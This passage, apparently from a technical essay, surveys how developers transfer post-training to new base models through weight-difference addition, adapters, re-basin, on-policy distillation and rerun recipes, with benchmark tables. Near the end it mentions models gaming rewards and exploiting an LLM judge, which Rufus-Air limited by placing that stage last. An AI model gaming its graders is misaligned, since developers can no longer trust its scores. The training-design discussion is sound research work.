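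Owners of specialised models can also benefit. Lin and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.0 Instruct on Turkish and added the weight changes to Llama 3.1 Instruct. This raised Llama 3.1's score on a Turkish version of MMLU from 27.7 to 43.2, the same as the Turkish Llama 3.0's score. In Sinhala, the transfer lowered the score slightly, from 33.0 to 32.3. It didn't help because the new model already did better in Sinhala than the old specialised one, which had scored 29.0.

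### How far the base can move

Comparisons between official releases mix the effects of the distance between the bases and the change in recipe. Lin and colleagues separated these effects by using five checkpoints, or saved versions, from a single pretraining run of OLMo 2 7B, three from the main stage and two from mid-training. They fine-tuned all five on the same 220,000 mathematics examples, calculated the weight difference for each, and added each difference to the other checkpoints. The table shows GSM8K scores for the last checkpoint.

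| Where the weight difference came from | Score on the final checkpoint (%) | Share of the gain recovered |
|---|---|---|
| No difference added | 65.5 | 0% |
| Main stage, 300,000 steps | 19.6 | −459% |
| Main stage, 600,000 steps | 17.3 | −482% |
| End of the main stage, 929,000 steps | 70.3 | 48% |
| Halfway through mid-training | 77.1 | 116% |
| Fresh fine-tuning of the final checkpoint | 75.5 | 100% |

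Adding the weight changes from the nearest checkpoint worked slightly better than fresh training. Those from the first two checkpoints severely degraded the model, even though the training run, architecture and fine-tuning data were the same. One round of mid-training halved the benefit, and many developers give their successor models far more training than that.

Lin and colleagues also conclude that a base model must reach a certain level of ability before it can use transferred changes, because the weaker, earlier checkpoints recovered much less than the later ones. The experiment can't really establish this, because the difference in training steps alone could explain the pattern. The two mid-training checkpoints are only 6,000 steps apart, while the earlier ones are about 300,000 steps apart.

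The kind of post-training probably matters too. *What a Weight Update Buys* (Shiromani, 2026) measured how far different stages of training moved the weights of Olmo 3 7B, relative to their overall size. Two long stretches of pretraining moved them by about 37%, SFT by about 15%, and RL by only about 0.1%. But the RL changes shifted the model's predictions between 388 and 1,508 times as much as random changes of the same size would have, compared with only about five times for SFT. On a base with a different internal arrangement, the direction of an old RL difference would no longer fit the model, so adding it would probably do almost nothing. An SFT difference is more than a hundred times larger, so it could do real harm.

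A developer that has saved checkpoints between training stages can transfer each stage's weight changes separately. *Selective Transfer of RL Updates for Visual Reasoning* (2026) isolates a reasoning model's RL changes by subtracting the checkpoint where RL began, rather than the original base. It then adds the dominant part of those changes to a related model that handles images. Blending the two models would also pull the image model towards the reasoning model's pre-RL weights, which are unrelated to the skill being transferred.

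### Training on from the merged model

A merged model can also be trained further. In the OLMo 2 experiment, Lin and colleagues fine-tuned the merged models on the same mathematics examples. The one that had dropped to 19.6% recovered to 78.6%, compared with 75.5% for the final checkpoint fine-tuned without added weight changes. The other merged versions of that checkpoint ended between 77.2% and 78.8%, so the choice of weight difference hardly affected the score after further training. Starting from a merged model also generally reduced the number of training steps needed to reach a given score.

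Some of this advantage may come from extra training, since each difference already contains one round of training on those examples. The gains also didn't extend consistently to three tests outside the training data, where one merged model scored 2 points higher than ordinary fine-tuning on GPQA Diamond, 2 points lower on word problems about tables, and about the same on the third.

A developer that releases models regularly could repeat the process, adding the accumulated weight changes to each new base model and then training a little more. With the checkpoint from the end of main pretraining as the base, the resulting model scored 67.0% on GSM8K, compared with 62.7% when only the previous version's fine-tuning was carried over and 60.4% when nothing was. With the final checkpoint, the three scores were 77.5%, 77.2% and 75.6%, so most of the benefit of carrying over changes from several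 versions disappeared once the base model was good at mathematics.

### Adapters that survive an update

Many companies train an adapter, a small set of extra weights added to a frozen base model, instead of fine-tuning the whole model. A provider might serve thousands of customers' adapters on one base, and an update to that base can break them all. *Adapt Once, Thrive with Updates* (Gu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) trained adapters for mathematics on Qwen2-7B and moved them to Qwen2.5-7B, which it describes as a further-pretrained version of the same model. Accuracy on GSM8K fell from 81.0% on the old base to 40.0% on the new one.

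After fine-tuning, activity in the attention layers looked much the same in both versions, but activity differed in the feed-forward layers, where earlier research suggests that models store much of their knowledge. The team's method, Trans-PEFT, therefore makes the adapter less dependent on the feed-forward layers. While the adapter trains on the old base, Trans-PEFT randomly blanks out some neurons in these layers, or skips a layer's output entirely, so that the adapter doesn't depend on a particular fact being stored in a particular place.

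Adapters made with Trans-PEFT scored 84.6% on GSM8K after the move to Qwen2.5, compared with 84.9% for adapters trained afresh on it. On the harder MATH problems, the scores were 47.7% and 49.3%, and results were similar for a move between two versions of InternLM. Ordinary adapters sometimes work after a move too. On HumanEval, one scored 75.6% on the new Qwen base, slightly more than a fresh adapter. The main drawback of Trans-PEFT is that the owner has to use it when first making the adapter, so it can't fix an existing one.

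Zhou, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking at the Right Size*, reuse a different kind of weight change. They removed about half the layers of the Qwen3-4B base and trained the smaller model to imitate the full one. They then added the resulting weight changes to cut-down copies of the instruct and reasoning versions. These models scored close to separately trained small models on mathematics. The reasoning versions did a little worse on other tasks, mostly because they garbled the markers around their reasoning. The method saves a developer money across the variants of one generation, but those variants all share the same base, so the result is little evidence about whether the weight changes would work on the next generation.

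### Making the changes fit an unrelated base

When two bases come from separate training runs, the obvious remedy is to reorder the units of one to match the other. Researchers call this re-basin, after the low-loss basin in which each model lies. TransFusion, a method by Rinaldi, Capitani and colleagues, first matches the old model's attention heads to the new one's, then matches the units within each pair of heads. It applies the same reordering to the weight difference before adding it to the new base. The method needs only the two sets of weights and no data.

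Reordering recovers little. *Bilinear Coordinate Alignment for Training-Free Task-Vector Transfer* (Son, Jung and colleagues, 2026) compared several methods for moving fine-tuning for eight classification tasks from one image model to another with the same architecture but different pretraining data. Methods that needed examples from the task got five per class.

| Method | Average accuracy (%) | Share of the gain recovered |
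|---|---|---|
| New base alone | 62.2 | 0% |
| Plain addition | 54.2 | −26% |
| TransFusion | 63.7 | 5% |
| Theseus | 68.9 | 22% |
| GradFix | 70.8 | 28% |
| BiCo | 80.0 | 58% |
| Fine-tuning the new base | 92.9 | 100% |

GradFix, from *Gradient-Sign Masking for Task Vector Transport Across Pre-Trained Models* (2025), uses a few labelled examples to calculate which direction each of the new model's weights should move to improve performance, and drops the old model's weight changes that go the other way. Theseus and BiCo instead rotate the weight changes, because a network may represent a concept as a pattern across many neurons, which matching neurons one by one can miss.

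BiCo, the method by Son and colleagues, starts from how training changes a layer. Each step of gradient descent adds a product of two things: the signals entering the layer, and the gradients showing how its output should change. The old difference is therefore written in the old model's "coordinates" on both sides. BiCo runs the same few examples through both bases, finds the rotation R_in that best lines up their incoming signals and the rotation R_out that best lines up their gradients, and converts the old difference τ_A into a new one:

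*τ_B = R_outᵀ τ_A R_in*

Theseus has the same form but lines up the layer's outputs rather than the gradients. Rinaldi, Panariello and colleagues (2026), who created it, report better results for it in *Transporting Task Vectors across Different Architectures without Training* than Son and colleagues do. It achieved about 42% of the gain with five examples per class on the same pair of pretraining datasets. Plain addition was harmless too in their experiment, gaining 0.3 points, probably because they chose the best strength for each difference on validation data, and a harmful difference does no damage if very little of it is added. Both rotation methods also work between models of different widths, where plain addition is impossible without padding.

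These results are encouraging for image classifiers, but each set of weight changes covered only one narrow task, such as recognising traffic signs. The language experiments were also too narrow for a developer's needs. Both teams moved changes from a larger T5 model, an older kind of language model, to a smaller one, and then trained a simple classifier on top. Nobody in these studies moved all of a modern model's post-training, including conversation, coding and tool use, between two separately pretrained bases. Theseus may be more useful as a head start for further training. In the image experiments, a model that began with the converted weight changes reached the same performance in 50 training steps as the plain base reached in 150.

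Li and Shen offer some hope that large language models can be lined up too. Their method adjusts both models at once, rotating and rescaling their weights as well as reordering them, without changing what either model does. It almost eliminated the barrier between language models with 160 million parameters and left only small barriers between models with billions. But they measured how well the blended models predicted text, and a blend can do that well without inheriting any post-training.

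### When the developer pretrains from scratch

Adding the old changes is even harder when the architecture is new, because many of the old weights have no counterpart in the new model. The Korean company Upstage faced this problem when it replaced the 102-billion-parameter Solar Open 1 with the 250-billion-parameter Solar Open 2. Both are mixture-of-experts models, which contain many sub-networks, or experts, and use only a few for each token. Solar Open 2 has 320 experts in each layer instead of 128, and three-quarters of its attention layers use a different mechanism.

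According to Upstage's *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026), the company copied the weights that had the same shape and function in the new model. These included parts of the attention layers and the token embeddings (the numbers that represent each token), which could be reused because the tokenizer was the same. The copied weights made up 5.69 billion parameters, or 2.3% of the new model. The other 97.7%, nearly all of it in the experts, started as random numbers.

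This limited copying sped up early training. In a test on a 200-billion-parameter model, it cut the text needed to reach a given loss from 21.5 billion tokens to 12.6 billion. But Upstage then trained the real model on about 12 trillion tokens, roughly a thousand times as many, and the test doesn't show how much of the advantage lasted. The company copied weights to make pretraining cheaper, not to carry over post-training. It trained twelve new specialist models and combined them to give the model its agent skills.

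So a developer that pretrains from scratch can't expect to add its old post-training weight changes to the new base, even if the architecture stays the same. Plain addition fails, and methods that convert the changes first have recovered around half the gain at best, on tasks much simpler than running a coding agent. The technique suits successors made by training the old base further. If OpenAI made GPT-5.2's base by training GPT-5.1's for longer, it could have tried adding the old weight changes with almost no compute, then trained further from the result. With a fresh pretraining run like the one Brockman described for Spud, it would have had to pass on the old model's skills by training the new model on the old one's text or token probabilities. A new model can learn from either, whatever its weights look like.

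## Using the old model as a teacher for the new one

A developer can use its old model to grade another model's writing as well as to generate answers, because the old model assigns a probability to every possible next token at each position in a text. On-policy distillation uses those probabilities to train the new model (the student) to behave like the old one (the teacher).

### How the teacher grades each token

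Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* (October 2025) describes the procedure. The student generates a response to a prompt. The teacher processes that response in one forward pass and assigns a probability to each token given the text before it. Each token gets a reward equal to the log of the teacher's probability minus the log of the student's. An RL algorithm makes tokens with positive rewards more likely and tokens with negative rewards less likely, and the updated student generates new responses.

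Training this way reduces the reverse KL divergence, a measure of how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's. After some preceding text s, it is

*KL(π_student ‖ π_teacher) = Σᵥ π_student(v | s) log(π_student(v | s) / π_teacher(v | s))*

where v runs over the possible next tokens. Suppose there are only two, "So" and "Wait". The student gives them 80% and 20%, and the teacher 40% and 60%. The divergence is 0.8 × log(0.8/0.4) + 0.2 × log(0.2/0.6), or about 0.33. If the student writes "So", the reward is log(0.4/0.8) = −0.69. If it writes "Wait", the reward is log(0.6/0.2) = 1.10. Training therefore shifts probability towards "Wait". By the time the student gives each token 50%, the divergence has dropped to 0.02, and it reaches zero when the two models agree.

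In ordinary RL, a model that writes 10,000 tokens and gets the answer wrong learns only that the attempt failed. Distillation gives it a reward for each token, which shows where it went wrong. In one example from Thinking Machines Lab, a small Qwen3 model treated a question about ice cubes in a frying pan as pure arithmetic. A larger Qwen3 model, acting as the teacher, gave low probabilities to the tokens that began each mistaken line of thought, but not to the wrong final answer, which was predictable from the text before it.

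Distillation also avoids a weakness of GRPO, which provides no training signal on a task when every attempt fails. In distillation, the rewards come from the teacher's probabilities, so the student can learn from a single attempt, even a failed one. *GLM-5* (2026), the technical report on a large open model, describes using one attempt per prompt for this reason.

Token-by-token grading assumes that both models split text into the same tokens. If they don't, a developer can compare the probabilities the models give to longer stretches of text that begin and end at the same place. Suppose the student writes a word as two tokens with probabilities of 50% and 80%, while the teacher has a single token for it at 60%. The developer multiplies the student's two probabilities to get 40% and compares that with the teacher's 60%. This method gives fewer rewards than grading every token, and it can't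 compare the models on words the student could have written but didn't, because the two vocabularies don't line up.

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that grading only the token the student wrote makes the updates noisy and often destabilises training, so DeepSeek compares the teacher's and student's probabilities for the whole vocabulary at every position. Some software can distil between models with different tokenizers, including KDFlow, which *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes. A developer that controls both models can avoid a tokenizer mismatch by keeping its old tokenizer, as Upstage did for Solar Open 2.

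### The cost compared with RL

The best-known cost comparison is in Alibaba's Qwen3 report. The Qwen team tried RL and on-policy distillation separately on a model that had already learned from a teacher's written answers. RL took 17,920 GPU-hours and raised the model's score on the 2024 AIME from 55.0% to 67.6%. Distillation took 1,800 GPU-hours and raised it to 74.4%. On GPQA Diamond, RL reached 61.3% and distillation 63.3%. At $2 per GPU-hour, the RL run would cost about $36,000 and the distillation run about $3,600.

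The distillation figure leaves out the cost of training the teacher, but a developer replacing an old model has already paid for that.

Thinking Machines Lab also measured how much less compute it takes to copy the result of RL than to run RL. It ran RL on the Qwen3-8B base model for 70 steps, then trained a fresh copy of the base to match the result. The copy caught up in fewer than 10 steps, with an estimated 50 to 100 times less compute. According to the company, RL spends most of its compute searching for good strategies, and a student that copies the final strategy can skip that search. The teacher and student started from identical weights, though, so a successor with a different base would probably save less.

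### Restoring skills after further training

The same company tested whether distillation could restore skills that a model loses when developers update its knowledge. It took the post-trained Qwen3-8B and trained it further on internal company documents, mixed with 30% ordinary chat. The model's score on questions about the documents rose from 18% to 36%, but its instruction-following score on IFEval fell from 85% to 79%. The company then trained the model on general chat prompts with the original Qwen3-8B as the teacher. The IFEval score recovered to 83%, and the score on the documents rose further, to 41%.

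Here an earlier model restored its own post-training in an updated version of itself, but the damage was mild. The distillation experiment started from the model trained on the milder mixture, not the one trained on documents alone, whose IFEval score had fallen to 45%. The student had also inherited most of its predecessor's post-training through its weights, which a newly pretrained base would not.

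### Who the teachers were in 2026

Several developers adopted a version with many teachers in 2026. In multi-teacher on-policy distillation (MOPD), a developer trains separate specialists in areas such as mathematics, coding and tool use, then trains one student on its own responses to prompts from all these areas. The specialist in each area grades the student's responses. Interconnects' *Frontier post-training recipe review with Finbarr Timbers* credits Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash with introducing the method in January 2026. It gives two reasons for the method's spread: RL on many areas at once tends to improve some at the expense of others, and separate teams can train specialists in parallel. Microsoft instead combined the specialists for MAI-Thinking-1 through SFT on their written traces.

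These systems could be mistaken for evidence that old models teach new ones. In the reports that identify the teachers, however, they come from the same generation as the student:

- **MiMo-V2-Flash.** The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes an SFT stage, then specialists made by RL in each area, then distillation into one model. The student matched or exceeded the best teacher in most areas.
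- **GLM-5.** The teachers were the final versions from earlier stages of the same training run. Later RL stages had weakened skills from earlier ones, and distillation brought them back.
- **Nemotron 3.5 Super.** *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) is the most explicit. Nvidia's student was a model 120 steps into RL, and every teacher had branched off from that same model.

It is less clear whether DeepSeek-V4's teachers were built on an older model. DeepSeek replaced its usual final round of mixed RL with distillation from more than ten specialists, but it doesn't say which base model they were built on. It was most likely V4's own base, since DeepSeek trained the specialists after V4's pretraining and designed its distillation system for teachers with trillions of parameters, while the previous model, V3.2, has 671 billion.

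According to Interconnects, DeepSeek V3.2 had its own set of RL-trained specialists, so DeepSeek could have used them as teachers. Instead, it adapted the V3.2 training pipeline and trained new specialists. It seems to have judged that the pipeline was worth reusing but the old specialists were not, at least as final teachers.

Even with a shared base, the transfer is incomplete. *On-Policy Transition Distillation* (You, Li and colleagues, 2026) distilled three specialists into a 1.5-billion-parameter model. The student caught up with the coding specialist but closed only 70% of the gap in mathematics and 65% in instruction-following. Overall, it closed about 75% of the gap, while a variant that also matched how the teachers' predictions changed from layer to layer closed about 90%.

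Distillation can also go on too long. Nvidia found that some benchmark scores peaked within a few steps and then fell. It therefore ran a second round aimed at chat quality, using the model from the first round as an extra teacher to preserve its other skills. *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (2026) describes a similar safeguard in MiMo-V2.5, whose training used a frozen copy of the student as one of the teachers.

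### Combining specialists without training

When specialists share a base, a developer can combine them without any training steps. In *Training-Free On-Policy Distillation*, Yang, Fan and colleagues (2026) started with two versions of Olmo 3 7B, one that had gone through RL on mathematics and one on code. Each specialist answered 256 problems in its own area. The researchers kept the correct answers, had each specialist read its own, and recorded the inputs that reached each layer. They then solved for the layer weights that best reproduce both specialists' outputs on those inputs:

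*W = W_base + (Σ_d Δ_d G_d)(Σ_d G_d)⁻¹*

Here Δ_d is specialist d's weight difference, and G_d summarises the inputs its layer usually receives. A change that matters for mathematical text therefore has less effect on code. Across seven benchmarks, the combined model averaged 61.1%, compared with 59.8% for the mathematics specialist, 53.6% for the coding specialist and 31.6% for the base. The method took a few GPU-hours per specialist.

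Results from simpler merging vary. *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (2026) reports that merging weights before any distillation closed 67% of the gap between a base and its specialists, but it cites another team whose equal-weight merge closed less than half. All these methods add weight differences, so they don't work across unrelated bases.

### Skills transfer better than facts

Ordinary benchmarks can't show whether a student has learned new facts or has become better at using what it knew. Tang and Yang (2026), in *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge*, used invented facts to tell these apart. They made 25 random tables, each giving an output digit for every pair of input digits, so a model could know an entry only by memorising it. The student learned 20 tables and practised using them in chains, where each step uses the result of the step before. One teacher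 knew all 25 tables. Another knew only the student's 20 but could solve branching problems, where the model must hold one result while it works out another.

The skill transferred well, but the facts mostly did not. Across four models from three families, students of the second teacher solved 79.1% of branching problems with structures they had never seen, compared with 0.7% for a control group. Students of the first teacher answered 13.1% of questions about the new tables correctly, but solved only 0.5% of problems that chained several of them together. Similarly, in a test with real material, distillation improved competition mathematics by 6.5 points but did not improve recall of recent facts.

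Reverse KL weights each token by the student's own probability, which helps explain this. Suppose the teacher gives the correct token 99% and the student gives it 0.1%, with one wrong alternative. The gradient on the correct token's logit is then only about 0.01. Forward KL weights tokens by the teacher's probabilities instead, which gives a gradient of 0.99. When Tang and Yang switched to forward KL, much of the factual transfer returned. SFT on the teacher's text also minimizes forward KL, so it passes on facts better than reverse KL does.

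This limitation may not matter much to a developer replacing an old model, since a new base usually has newer and broader knowledge. An outdated teacher could remove some of that knowledge, which is a greater danger and one the experiment didn't test. If the successor correctly names a product released after the teacher's knowledge cutoff, the teacher may give that name a very low probability, and training will then make the successor less likely to produce it. Choosing prompts that don't depend on recent facts should reduce the risk.

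### What makes a good teacher

As with written traces, a more accurate teacher isn't always better. In *Distilling the Shape of Uncertainty*, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026) compared two teachers for each of two students. One teacher was a larger model trained with the same recipe as the student, and the other had gone through additional RL. The researchers also made two sets of 7,000 mathematics problems, one that both teachers had solved and one that both had got wrong. The table shows the students' average scores on six mathematics benchmarks.

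| Student (score before) | Teacher | After problems both teachers solved (%) | After problems both teachers failed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-1.5B (25.5%) | Larger, same recipe (7B) | 24.9 | 25.5 |
| | Additional RL (1.5B) | 29.9 | 31.6 |
| Qwen3-1.7B (13.0%) | Larger, same recipe (8B) | 13.2 | 14.2 |
| | Additional RL (4B) | 26.4 | 26.7 |

The teachers with additional RL helped students even on problems the teachers couldn't solve, while the other teachers barely helped on problems they could solve. The researchers attribute much of the difference to the places in a solution where a model gives significant probability to several ways to continue. RL changes those places, and the students learned the new pattern. When they changed an unhelpful teacher's pattern of uncertainty to match a helpful one's, without changing which tokens it preferred, the student improved.

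This is encouraging for reusing a predecessor as a teacher, because an old model has learned things from months of RL that a new base model hasn't, even if it often gets hard problems wrong. It would be less useful for a successor that had already been trained with similar RL.

A predecessor may still be a poor match for its successor. In *When Do We Need On-Policy Distillation?*, Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2026) measured how many of a student's 64 likeliest next tokens were also among the teacher's 64 likeliest. They compared standard distillation, in which the student writes fresh responses during training, with a version in which it writes them all once beforehand. The fixed responses gave better results for 14 of 17 teacher-student pairs, and their advantage tended to be larger when the overlap was smaller. At 62.5% overlap, a Qwen3-1.7B student rose from 9.0% to 26.2% with fresh responses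 and to 39.8% with fixed ones. At 89.3% overlap, a Nemotron student reached 74.1% with both methods.

The likely reason is that a mismatched student's responses grow longer and stranger during training, until the teacher is scoring text unlike anything it would generate. All 17 pairs were of models from the same family, so a new base from the same developer could overlap with the old model more or less than these pairs did. Measuring the overlap first takes little compute. Training on fixed responses was also up to 11 times faster.

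A raw base model needs some preparation before it can learn this way. *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* puts a short round of SFT first when the teachers come from separate training pipelines. Zhao and colleagues found that this step lowered the final scores of two students that could already follow instructions, so it is probably best used only on new bases that need it.

### When the student is already stronger

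A successor should eventually outperform its predecessor, so imitating the predecessor is an odd goal. In 2023, researchers at OpenAI raised the related question of whether a strong model can learn from a weaker supervisor and surpass it, which they called weak-to-strong generalization. They wanted to know how people might one day supervise models more capable than themselves. Strong students often outperformed the weak models that labelled their training data, but later methods of this kind often recovered only part of the benefit of strong supervision.

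On-policy distillation makes the problem worse because it trains the student to match the teacher's exact probabilities. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (Feng, Gao and colleagues, 2026), the 7-billion-parameter student scored 56.7% on the 2024 AIME before distillation, and the 1.5-billion-parameter teacher scored 51.3%. Ordinary distillation lowered the student's score to about 50%.

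Their solution is to transfer only what RL changed in the teacher. They compare the teacher's probabilities after RL (π_T) with those before it (π_ref), and train the student (π_S) towards

*π_new ∝ π_S × (π_T / π_ref)^(1/α)*

where α controls how far the student may move from its starting point. Suppose RL raised the teacher's probability of writing "Wait" from 10% to 30%, with "So" as the only alternative, while the student already gives "Wait" 40%. Imitation would lower the student to 30%. With α = 1, this formula raises it to 72%, because RL had made "Wait" three times as likely. With this method the 7-billion-parameter student rose to 63.1%.

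One part of the experiment comes close to a transfer between generations, since the small teacher descends from a Qwen2.5 model and two of the students were newer Qwen3 models. Qwen3-1.7B rose from 48.3% to 58.3%, and Qwen3-4B, which was already far ahead of the teacher, rose from 72.5% to 77.6%. The transfer to Qwen3-1.7B took about 32 GPU-hours, while another team used more than 5,000 to get a similar result by running RL directly on that model. However, the students were finished models rather than new bases, and the tests covered only mathematics. The method also needs a copy of the old model from before its RL, so developers have a reason to save one.

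Park, Bae and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation*, let the student do its own RL and use the teacher only to speed it up. They calculate the ordinary RL update g from the grader's rewards, and the direction d in which RL had moved the teacher's predictions. They then enlarge the part of the update that lies along that direction:

*g_new = g + λ(d · g)d*

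With λ = 0.5, that part becomes 1.5 times as large whether it points with or against the teacher's change, so the grader still determines what counts as an improvement. The table shows results for Qwen3 teachers with 4 billion parameters and students with 8 billion. The trained students' scores are averages over five points during training, so they depend on how fast the students learn as well as on their final performance.

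| Model | Logic and number puzzles (%) | Mathematics (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 44.7 | 38.7 |
| Student before training | 5.0 | 26.0 |
| Student with RL alone | 41.8 | 39.4 |
| Student with ordinary distillation | 42.8 | 39.4 |
| Student with teacher-guided RL | 55.2 | 51.9 |

Ordinary distillation recovered about 100% of the gain from RL alone on both kinds of problem. It improved quickly but then levelled off near the teacher's score. In a run twice as long, with four puzzle specialists as teachers and one student, ordinary distillation averaged 43.1%, RL 47.7%, and the guided version 58.8%. In another test, a teacher that scored 29% on one type of puzzle helped its student reach about 88%.

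Park and colleagues also tried the method from Feng's team on the 2024 AIME, where it averaged 35.0%, compared with 46.9% for ordinary distillation. The two teams' results may differ because their students started at different levels. Park's student began far below its teacher, so it had much to gain from imitation, while several of Feng's students were already ahead of their teachers. The method is also sensitive to its settings, and Park's team used those from the original paper.

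Other methods take the student beyond its teacher by exaggerating the changes that training made to the teacher. In *Learning beyond Teacher*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen3-4B student to move further in the direction that RL had taken its specialist teachers, which had started as copies of the student. The student outperformed all of them. *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (2026) instead adds the difference between two weak models' predictions to those of the student's own base model, and reports gains even when every teacher is weaker than the student.

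A weaker predecessor can therefore save its successor some RL, but the methods that surpass the teacher by the most in Park's comparison still need the old tasks and graders. Park's team reached the teacher's level with 33% to 67% fewer updates than RL alone, a much smaller saving than the tenfold one in Qwen3's comparison, where the student only had to imitate its teacher. The study presents its experiment as a stand-in for successive releases, but both of Park's models belonged to the Qwen3 generation.

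### Did GPT-5.4 teach GPT-5.5?

One commentator has suggested that OpenAI may have partly distilled GPT-5.5 from advanced versions of GPT-5.4, much as DeepSeek distilled V4 from specialists. This is a conjecture based on what is technically possible, not on anything OpenAI has disclosed. If correct, it would help explain how OpenAI could have a model on a new base ready for release so quickly, since it would not have had to repeat all of GPT-5.4's RL.

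According to the commentary, this approach would probably give a worse result than running RL on models built on GPT-5.5's own base, whether OpenAI did that directly or used those models as teachers. The experiments with weaker teachers support this, since ordinary distillation levelled off near the teacher's score. GPT-5.5 clearly outscored GPT-5.4 on Terminal-Bench 2.0, so if GPT-5.4 was a teacher, OpenAI probably combined its guidance with further training on the new base.

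## Rerunning the training recipe on a new base model

When OpenAI replaced GPT-5.4, it kept at least its knowledge of how to do post-training. A recipe puts that knowledge in usable form by specifying the order of the stages, the algorithm for each, the proportions of the data mixture, and settings such as the learning rate.

The algorithms are the easiest part to rerun. SFT, DPO and GRPO work with token probabilities and scores, so the same code can train almost any language model. The order of the stages can usually stay the same too, because RL needs a model that sometimes succeeds, and SFT provides one. The best data mixture is less certain to transfer, since it depends on what the base model can already do. Hyperparameters transfer least reliably, because a learning rate that suits one model can damage another of a different size or architecture.

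### Recipes that worked on another base

Ai2 developed its Tülu 3 recipe on Meta's Llama 3.1 models, then applied it to its own OLMo 2, which came from an unrelated pretraining run. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2024) says that all the stages carried over easily. The team kept most of the SFT data but adjusted the learning rates and made new preference pairs that included OLMo 2's own responses. The team also tried removing the multilingual examples, since OLMo 2 was not meant to be multilingual, but the average score fell by about half a point.

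DeepSeek ran a more controlled test in September 2025 with DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp. It took the base of its previous model, V3.1-Terminus, and gave it an attention mechanism that uses less compute because each token draws on only a selected part of the earlier text. It then trained this base on roughly 950 billion more tokens and repeated the previous model's post-training with the same stages, algorithms and data, so that any difference in results would come from the new attention mechanism.

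| Test | V3.1-Terminus | V3.2-Exp |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 80.7 | 79.9 |
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 88.4 | 89.3 |
| HMMT 2025 (mathematics) | 86.1 | 83.6 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 68.4 | 67.8 |
| BrowseComp (web research) | 38.5 | 40.1 |

The scores barely moved, and DeepSeek attributes some of the drops to the new model writing shorter reasoning. The recipe worked unchanged on a base with a different attention mechanism, but that base was built directly from the old one. Olmo Hybrid, which Ai2 pretrained from scratch with a new architecture, did worse than Olmo 3 at extended reasoning after the same post-training. DeepSeek also didn't develop a recipe for the new base, so it is unknown whether one would have done better.

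### Nine million second-hand examples

Amazon's Rufus-Air is a test of how far a team can get with data that others made for other models. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes eight stages of post-training on GLM-4.5-Air-Base, a public mixture-of-experts model with 106 billion parameters. The team starts with SFT, then runs separate rounds of RL for reasoning, coding, instruction following, general tool use, software engineering and web search, and a final round for the quality of open-ended answers.

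The SFT data consisted of nine million examples from 17 public datasets. The team converted them to one format and screened them but didn't rewrite any responses. Some responses came from models that were well out of date by 2026, including DeepSeek-V2-Chat and Mixtral-8x22B. After SFT alone, the model scored 90.8% on the 2025 AIME, compared with 84.2% for GLM-4.5-Air, the finished model that the base model's developer had released. It scored lower on GPQA, at 68.2% to GLM-4.5-Air's 73.9%.

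The table compares the final Rufus-Air with that official model and with Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-3, which uses the same base. The Amazon team tested all three with the same software.

| Test | Rufus-Air | GLM-4.5-Air | INTELLECT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 88.3 | 84.2 | 83.8 |
| GPQA (science) | 75.6 | 73.9 | 72.4 |
| IFBench (following instructions) | 76.9 | 33.6 | 29.3 |
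| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 65.6 | 50.6 | 46.0 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command line) | 42.7 | 24.7 | 25.8 |
| Arena-Hard v2 (creative writing) | 53.0 | 60.3 | 45.4 |

All three recipes produced similar scores in mathematics and science, but their IFBench scores differed by up to 48 points. A developer that reruns an old recipe therefore risks losing more in instruction-following and agent work, where recipes have improved a lot, than in competition mathematics.

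The comparison with GLM-4.5-Air makes second-hand data look somewhat better than it is, because that model dates from mid-2025 and the Amazon team could use another year of public data and methods. The team also didn't train a version with freshly written responses, so it is unknown how much of the gain from fresh responses the second-hand data recovered.

### What had to be checked again

Even a good recipe needs checking at each stage. In Rufus-Air, RL on reasoning raised the GPQA score from 68.2% to 73.5% but lowered the 2025 AIME score from 90.8% to 88.0%. The SWE-bench Verified score was 67.8% after the software-engineering stage but fell to 65.6% by the end of training, since every later stage changes the same weights.

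Chang, Cheng and colleagues ordered the stages mainly by how easily a model could game the rewards. Stages with reliable graders, such as code tests, came early. The round that relied on a judge's assessment of open-ended answers came last, which limited the time the model had to exploit the judge. This principle probably transfers better than any particular list of stages. The team put reasoning before instruction-following because of its earlier experiments, and that order held up on the new base, where instruction-following training produced a larger gain after RL on reasoning than straight after SFT.

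Some steps in a training recipe depend on the model's architecture. In a mixture-of-experts model, the software that generates attempts and the software that trains on them can send the same token to different experts, which makes RL unstable. The Amazon team recorded which experts were used during generation and replayed those choices during training. If a developer moved from a dense model to a mixture of experts, its old recipe would not include this step.

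Old data also needs screening against new tests. The team removed 4,187 examples that overlapped or nearly overlapped with its benchmarks. Of these, 3,321 overlapped with Terminal-Bench 2.0, all from one synthetic dataset. Most of the confirmed overlaps in mathematics were problems from the 2024 AIME. A developer that reuses an old dataset without this check could mistake memorised answers for successful transfer.

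### When the same RL works on only one base

RL strengthens things a model already does, so a recipe can succeed because of a habit specific to one base model. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) found an extreme case in *Spurious Rewards*, where they ran RL on Qwen2.5-Math-7B and measured its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of competition math problems. Rewarding correct answers raised accuracy by 29.1 points, rewarding incorrect answers raised it by 24.1, and random rewards raised it by 21.4. The incorrect-answer and random rewards often brought no gain on Llama 3 and OLMo 2 models.

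The researchers attribute the effect to clipping, a safeguard in GRPO that stops rewarding increases in a token's probability beyond a set ratio, typically 1.2 times its starting value. Random rewards should otherwise cancel out, because every response is as likely to gain as to lose. A token that starts at 2% reaches the limit at 2.4%, but one that starts at 90% would reach it at 108%, which is impossible, so clipping never limits its increase. Over many updates, the model drifts towards what it was already likely to write.

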